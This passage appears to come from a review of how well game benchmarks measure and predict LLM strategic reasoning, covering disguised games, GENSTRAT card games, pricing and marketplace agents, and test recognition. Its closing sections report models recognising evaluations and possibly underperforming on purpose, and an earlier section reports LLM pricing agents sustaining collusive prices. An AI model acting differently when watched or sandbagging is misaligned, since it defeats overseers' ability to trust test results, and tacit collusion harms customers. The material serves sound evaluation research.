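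High scores alone don't show whether a model is reasoning, because a model that recognises tic-tac-toe behind the disguise can still use what it remembers about the game. In the most informative case, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only 26% of its summaries when 5 was added to every number, but it still chose a best move 99% of the time. Rada and Lisý take this as evidence that the model was reasoning about the position.

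That explanation seems more likely, but there are two reasons to doubt it. First, a model can recognise a game without naming it in a summary. Second, the version with numbers from 1 to 9 is also a well-known puzzle, and most models played it at least as well as ordinary tic-tac-toe. A model that subtracted 5 from each number would be playing a familiar game without ever mentioning tic-tac-toe.

The river story is a partial exception to the overall result. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 fell from about 95% to about 71%, and both named the game less often than in most of the other disguises. They may have relied on recognising the game, or they may have found the story harder to follow. Comparing their moves in similar positions, between replies that named tic-tac-toe and replies that didn't, would help to distinguish these explanations.

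The disguises also made the models use more tokens. GPT-5.4 used about 800 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and about 3,600 in the river story, though its results barely changed. A familiar presentation may therefore reduce the number of tokens a model uses, even if the model can play as well without it. Under a tight token limit, the same disguise could have caused a large drop in score, which a tester might have mistaken for proof of memorisation.

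### Does a changing horizon rule out recall?

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models in their prisoner's dilemma tournaments were reasoning. They varied the chance that a match would end after each round, aiming to make memorised play unreliable, and the models discussed both the opponent and how long the match might last in their written explanations.

Varying the likely length of matches rules out one kind of recall for Gemini 2.5 Flash. It almost stopped cooperating when matches were likely to be short, so it wasn't repeating one fixed answer to the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4o mini made no such change, so this kind of recall can't be ruled out for it.

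But "cooperate in long games, defect in short ones" is a textbook lesson. A model could apply it without calculating anything, and could explain its choice by repeating the standard argument. The tournaments also used the most familiar payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0).

A tester can check whether a model calculates or recalls a lesson about the repeated prisoner's dilemma by changing one payoff while keeping the game's expected length fixed. Suppose each match has a 40% chance of ending after every round, and the opponent cooperates until the model defects, then defects in every later round. With the usual payoffs, cooperating is better, because always cooperating earns 3/0.4 = 7.5 points on average and always defecting earns 5 + 0.6 × 1/0.4 = 6.5. If mutual defection pays 2 instead of 1, defecting is better, because always defecting now earns 5 + 0.6 × 2/0.4 = 8. A model that responds only to the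 length of the game will behave the same way in both versions.

### Memorised answers and knowledge that transfers

Reasoning can draw on remembered knowledge. A person who learned in class how to solve a zero-sum game can solve new ones, so they have done more than memorise an answer. A test should therefore measure how wide a range of games a model can apply its knowledge to.

"Paper beats rock" is a memorised fact that stops being true when the rules change, but several of the older models seem to have used it anyway. Making the opponent's options equally good is a general method that gives the even mix in ordinary rock-paper-scissors and the 1/5, 1/5, 3/5 mix in the tripled game. A model also transfers knowledge when it recognises that a story about crossing a river is tic-tac-toe and uses what it knows about that game. This draws on memory, but a model that couldn't do it would be less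 capable.

A tester can use Nim to check whether a model knows a general strategy or has only memorised particular positions. In a two-pile game where whoever takes the last stone wins, the usual strategy is to leave the opponent two equal piles. This works for piles of any size, so the tester can change the sizes and see whether the model still follows it.

Now suppose that players may take at most three stones at a time, and the piles contain 6 and 1. Making the piles equal would mean taking five stones, which is no longer allowed. The winning move is to take one stone from the larger pile, leaving 5 and 1. Whatever the opponent does, the player can respond by leaving either two piles of one stone or a single pile of four, and wins from both. The usual rule gives no legal move here, but a model that understands why the rule works can still look for a position where it has an answer to every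 reply.

Textbooks cover this version too, so success wouldn't prove that the model worked out the strategy itself. A tester can go further by using a program to set the limit, the pile sizes and any forbidden moves, and calculating the best move for each combination.

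## Checking whether a score predicts play elsewhere

A model that wins at Nim with any pile sizes and limits has learned more than a list of positions, but its score only measures how well it plays Nim. More evidence is needed to predict how it will do beyond that game, which is usually what people want from a score for strategic reasoning.

### Three predictions and a control

If a model does well in a set of card games, someone might predict that it will also do well in new card games of the same kind, in other kinds of games, or as an agent that bargains for a real client.

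| Prediction | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The model will do well in new games of the same kind | Results in newly generated games, compared with forecasts made before play |
| It will do well in other kinds of game | Results in games with different rules, goals and payoffs |
| It will do well in deployment | Results of real work by several models, compared with game scores measured beforehand |

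Each comparison needs many models. With only two, a meaningless score will put them in the right order half the time.

The check also needs a control for general capability. Larger and newer models tend to be better at most things, so chess scores might predict negotiation results without measuring strategic skill. In that case, a general ranking of models would predict the results just as well.

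A partial correlation is one way to check this. Let *r*ₓᵧ be the correlation between the game score and the result to be predicted, and let *r*ₓ𝓏 and *r*ᵧ𝓏 be their correlations with general capability. The partial correlation is

(*r*ₓᵧ − *r*ₓ𝓏*r*ᵧ𝓏) / √((1 − *r*ₓ𝓏²)(1 − *r*ᵧ𝓏²)).

If game scores and negotiation results correlate at 0.8, but each correlates at 0.9 with general capability, the partial correlation between them is (0.8 − 0.81)/0.19, or about −0.05. Once general capability is known, game scores add almost nothing to a prediction of negotiation results.

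### How GENSTRAT generates games

The revised version of the GENSTRAT study, by Shadarevian and colleagues, tests transfer to new games and includes such a control. Its generator produces two-player zero-sum betting games with hidden information, a family that includes Kuhn poker. It uses a random seed to choose the deck, hand size, betting order and events between bets, such as auctions or chances to peek at an opponent's card. It then builds the rulebook from prewritten descriptions of each part.

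One of these games uses eight cards, the 10, jack, queen and king of two suits. Each player starts with three cards and 10 chips, and puts 3 chips in the pot. Before any second round of betting, each player can peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% risk of paying a chip, and then both draw another card. A hand scores the sum of its ranks, plus 3 for a pair of jacks and minus 3 for each king, so players can't rely on the usual ranking of poker hands.

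Random combinations of rules can produce bad games, so the program plays each candidate 2,000 times with random moves and rejects it if it runs too long, strongly favours one seat or contains rules that rarely apply. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed, and the researchers picked 50 that were as different from one another as possible. They measured each game's complexity in five ways.

| Measure | What it captures |
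|---|---|
| State space | How many distinct situations the players can face |
| Temporal contingency | How much the best action now depends on what happens later |
| Opponent dependence | How much the relative value of actions depends on who the opponent is |
| Private information | How much a player gains by planning around its own cards |
| Precision | How much a small departure from the best action costs |

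All five measures come from simulations with simple programmed players, so they don't depend on how well language models play. The combined score used to pick the eight hardest games does depend on the models' results, which could have exaggerated the 1.7-fold gap on those games. But choosing eight games by temporal contingency alone gives nearly the same gap, 1.6-fold.

Twelve models played 40,412 matches. Each match was a single deal, and each pair of models played every deal twice, swapping seats. The models had no information about their opponents and no memory of earlier deals.

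The difference between two models' ratings predicts how many more chips one will gain than the other. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rating, 0.72, and Llama 3.3 70B the lowest, −2.56, a difference of 3.28. In a match between them, Astra should therefore win about 1.64 chips on average and Llama should lose as many. The order of the top four models is less certain because their ratings are too close to separate reliably.

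### Play against the equilibrium

The researchers solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten of the models play against an equilibrium strategy. The five leading models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal with a 95% interval from −0.24 to 0.28. The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. The leading models therefore made few choices that were bad against an equilibrium player.

The researchers also calculated the regret of 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the solved games, assuming equilibrium play for the rest of the deal. Astra had zero regret in 99.1% of its decisions. On the easiest third of the benchmark, the leading models as a group had zero regret in 98% of decisions and the weakest models in 89%. On the hardest third, the figures were 93% and 69%.

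These figures provide little evidence about the hardest games, most of which are too large to solve. The researchers could score decisions in only two of the 16 games in the hardest third of the benchmark.

A model can also have zero regret without randomising, because every action the equilibrium strategy randomises between is equally good against an equilibrium opponent. The researchers repeated the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium strategy randomises, and Astra changed its answer in only 9% of those situations. In these games, an opponent could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal by exploiting this predictability if all of Astra's other moves followed the equilibrium.

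Playing close to equilibrium can lower a model's rating. In one three-card game, both players know who holds the queen, and in equilibrium the other player should bluff with the jack 9/13 of the time. Astra calculated this frequency and bluffed against Llama, which called every time, so Astra lost six chips on each bluff. Astra came first overall, but its strength in this game was −0.95.

### From card games to a market and a negotiation

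To test whether the ratings predicted results in new games of the same kind, Shadarevian and colleagues generated ten more games and finalized their forecasts before any model played. The rank correlation between forecast and result was 0.96, where 1 means the two orderings are identical and −1 means one reverses the other. The forecasts were also roughly right about the size of the differences. A predicted advantage of one chip corresponded to an actual advantage of 0.81 chips on average.

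They then used games less like the original ones. The correlation was 0.83 in ten generated card games without betting. They also built six games of other kinds.

| Game | What players do | Rank correlation with the original ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | Pursue secret objectives, then accuse each other | 0.88 |
| Market Salad | Draft cards while avoiding a harmful rank | 0.66 |
| Declare Race | Decide when to make a declaration that the opponent can challenge | 0.84 |
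| Board game | Move on a hexagonal board they can only partly see | 0.79 |
| Market | Compete to sell products over several rounds | 0.78 |
| Bargaining | Negotiate four terms of a contract | 0.82 |
| All six combined | | 0.95 |

Each game had only 30 or 36 pairs of deals, so chance probably explains part of the lower correlations for single games. But models are also better at some games than others. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in the board game and third in the market, but between sixth and eighth in the three card games. A rating therefore predicts a model's average over many games better than its result in a single game.

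The market and the bargaining game are general-sum, so the ratings' predictive power isn't limited to zero-sum games. In the bargaining game, however, the ratings correlated more strongly with how much a model earned for itself (0.82) than with how much value the two sides created together (0.54). A company choosing an agent for a long business relationship may care more about the value created together.

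These results probably don't come from models recalling poker. A game's similarity to known poker games didn't predict how closely its results followed the overall ranking, after accounting for the five complexity measures.

Skill at reading rules is harder to exclude. The rulebooks for the 50 games run from about 8,600 to nearly 39,000 characters, and their length explained part of Llama's weakness in games with many possible situations. All the new games also came with written rulebooks, so a model that loses track of long instructions would do badly in both sets of games.

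### Is it more than general capability?

Shadarevian and colleagues used LMArena's text leaderboard as a general ranking, which is based on people's votes for the better of two answers. The table ranks the ten models that played all six new games.

| Model | Original betting games | Six new games | LMArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3 | 2 | 2 |
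| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 |

LMArena's ranking has a correlation of 0.72 with both the original games' ranking and the new games' ranking. Controlling for LMArena, the partial correlation between the original and new games is therefore (0.95 − 0.72²)/(1 − 0.72²), or about 0.90, with a wide 95% interval of 0.34 to 1.00. The researchers had also fixed a version of the test in advance, using three of the new games, and it gave 0.98, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.00.

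The original games clearly predicted the new ones better than LMArena did, but the size of the advantage depends heavily on two models, Astra and Fable. All three rankings have the same five models in the top half, and knowing only which five would give a correlation of 0.87 with the new games. Within the top five, LMArena's order differs from that of the new games only because Astra and Fable swap places. Among the other eight models, the partial correlation is about 0.69.

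LMArena scores are also a fairly weak control, because people's votes depend on style and helpfulness as well as reasoning. Scores on difficult mathematics or coding problems would be a stricter control. They might predict results in the new games better, in which case the betting-game scores would add less to the prediction.

### What single deals leave out

The tournament provides little evidence about how well models adapt to an opponent. A single deal shows very little about how the other player behaves, and the models kept no information from one deal to the next. The gap between the strongest and weakest models was also smaller in games where the best action depended more on the opponent.

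A language model graded samples of the playing models' written reasoning. The playing models tended to earn more when they reasoned about their own cards in games where private information mattered, or planned ahead in games with high temporal contingency. Reasoning about the opponent was not linked to higher earnings in the games where it should have helped most.

In another experiment, the models played against programmed strategies, and seeing the opponent's program in the prompt raised their winnings by an average of 0.72 chips per game. In five solved games, GPT-5.4 earned about as much as the best response when it saw the program. When it didn't, its winnings were 81% of the way from those of the worst response to those of the best. The ratings may therefore not predict results in repeated games, where a player has to work out the opponent's strategy. Shadarevian and colleagues also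 leave cooperative games, games with more than two players and agents' work outside games to future research.

### Predicting what a model tends to do

Even if a model's skill carries over to other games, its dispositions may not. Affonso found that cooperation carried over to some games but not to others. GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated least in the prisoner's dilemma, also trusted other players very little. But in bargaining games, models demanded between 32% and 51% of the available amount, and their cooperation rates did not predict their demands.

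In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) used a model's behaviour in 5 to 10 game-theoretic scenarios to predict its behaviour in others. They analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven models. On average, the predictions explained 51% of the variation in behaviour (*R*² = 0.51), and in the best case 70%. An earlier abstract of the study reported only the best case.

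An *R*² of 0.51 means the forecasts' typical error was about 70% (√0.49) of the error from always predicting the average. That accuracy is useful for such a short test but leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one decision.

Za and colleagues conclude that such tests can support risk assessment before deployment, but their results also show how a forecast could fail. The same instruction to be "rational" moved different families of models in opposite directions, so a forecast made without that instruction might not hold for an agent that receives it. Models also cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match their own as they did with copies of themselves. A tester who thought they cooperated because they recognised a copy would make the wrong prediction about such strangers.

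A test of a different disposition shows how easily operating instructions can change behaviour. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) had models direct tractors in a harvesting game. When an animal blocked the route, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used a little more fuel. The prompt stated that the models' morality counted towards the score but didn't mention how they should treat animals.

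Adding four lines about how the tractors worked raised the share of animals that Claude Sonnet 5 killed from 3% to 18%, and the share for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 4% to 39%. Irrelevant text of the same length made no difference. Deployed agents usually have far more operating instructions, so a disposition measured with a short prompt may not persist.

Two tests of the same broad disposition can also rank models differently. Four of the models had taken another test of concern for animals, in which they booked travel for customers. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best of the four on that test and worst in the harvesting game. Brazilek and colleagues explain that the travel test measures whether a model notices a harm that nobody has pointed out, while the game measures whether it will give something up to avoid a harm it has been shown.

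### Pricing agents

Setting prices is a practical task that closely resembles a repeated game. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market. Each run lasted 300 periods. Each model saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits, and was told to maximise long-run profit. The models could communicate only through their prices.

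The market has the structure of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the simplest version, each unit costs a firm 1, and firm 1's sales at prices *p*₁ and *p*₂ are

100 × exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [exp((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + exp((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1].

In the one-period equilibrium, both firms charge about 1.47 and earn about 22. If both charge 1.92, the price a monopolist owning both firms would choose, each earns about 34. But if one firm cuts its price to 1.66, it earns about 41 in that period and the other earns 20. By the formula from the section on repeated games, permanent retaliation can sustain the high price if the chance of another period is at least about 0.4.

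The main experiment used GPT-4 with two prompts. One repeated the goal of making a profit, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the one-period equilibrium under both, but the profit prompt led to higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. When asked, models given the profit prompt also answered that lower prices sell more, so the difference came from the prompt's emphasis rather than missing knowledge.

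Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' written plans affected their prices. They returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced a model's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war. Prices then rose substantially, which is good evidence that concern about price wars helped keep prices high. In the August 2026 version of the study, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2.

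These experiments show how a game score could mislead someone choosing an agent. Firms that keep prices high are cooperating with each other at their customers' expense. A benchmark that rewards the highest total payoff for the players would count this as success, because customers are not players. However, the study doesn't show that models with high cooperation scores charge higher prices, since Fish and colleagues did not compare the two. The results also come from a simulated market, which is closer to deployment than a payoff table is, rather than from deployed agents.

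### A marketplace with real goods

Anthropic's Project Deal comes closer to ordinary use, because its Claude agents bargained over things people owned. The 69 employees who took part each had $100 to spend. Anthropic ran the market four times, and the employees exchanged goods according to the results of one run. In two of the other runs, each employee was equally likely to be represented by Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

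Across the four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku on average, and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences were considerable. In the two mixed runs, employees represented by Opus also completed about two more deals than those represented by Haiku. Anthropic assigned the models at random in those runs, so the choice of model probably caused the difference.

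The results don't validate any game score. With only two models, both from the same company, any ranking that puts Opus above Haiku would have predicted the winner, even a ranking by size. A proper test would first measure the game scores of perhaps ten models, then assign the models to clients at random and compare their earnings, controlling for general capability. GENSTRAT's bargaining game gives some reason to expect a link, but neither that study nor the ones on forecasting, pricing or trading tested whether game scores predict results for real clients.

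The tester would also have to decide what counts as a good result. Of the 28 employees who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 with Haiku. Chance could easily produce such a split, so it isn't clear that the better prices made employees more satisfied.

Instructions had a different effect here than in the pricing study. Some employees asked for aggressive bargaining, but this made no significant difference to what they received or paid once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Sensitivity to wording in one task therefore may not carry over to another.

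### When a scenario looks like a test

Even a realistic game may poorly predict how models behave in deployment if they recognise it as a test and change their behaviour. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models recognise tests by asking them whether each of 746 transcripts came from an evaluation (413 did) or from a real chat or coding session (333 did).

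The models' scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real transcript, so guessing would score 0.5. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

These scores depend partly on how the researchers collected the transcripts. Every model rated real sessions with Claude as less test-like than sessions with GPT or Gemini models, so a different mixture of sources could change the ranking. Li and colleagues partly corrected for this. They measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, not whether models consider the possibility unprompted or act on it.

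*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes could separate test prompts from deployment prompts in all six models tested. As with probes for beliefs about an opponent, this shows that the information is present in the models but not that they use it.

Several other experiments cited by Li and colleagues suggest that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. When researchers altered activations related to recognising tests, the models behaved differently on safety tests. A model that works out which behaviour a test measures may also act strategically, so Brazilek and colleagues left the treatment of animals out of the scoring criteria listed in the harvesting game's prompt.

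A model can probably recognise a payoff table with two lettered options as a test more easily than a request to negotiate a contract. Recognising the test could raise its cooperation score if it tries to look good, or lower the score if it decides that defecting in an imaginary game harms nobody. A model could also hide its ability by playing badly on purpose. The tester can't correct a score for recognition without knowing whether recognition raised or lowered it.

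One way to check whether a score predicts play elsewhere is to present the same decision with and without a statement that it is a test. Another is to use a more realistic setting. For example, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* turned some of its games into a chief executive's financial decisions to check whether the models' errors about opponents persisted.

If every model cooperates 20 percentage points less in deployment than in the test, the test overstates their cooperation rates but still ranks them correctly. The ranking can be wrong if some models change more than others. For example, a model that cooperates 70% of the time in the test and 50% in deployment would rank above one that cooperates 60% of the time in both, even though it cooperates less in deployment. Since models differ in how well they recognise tests, testers should check each one separately.
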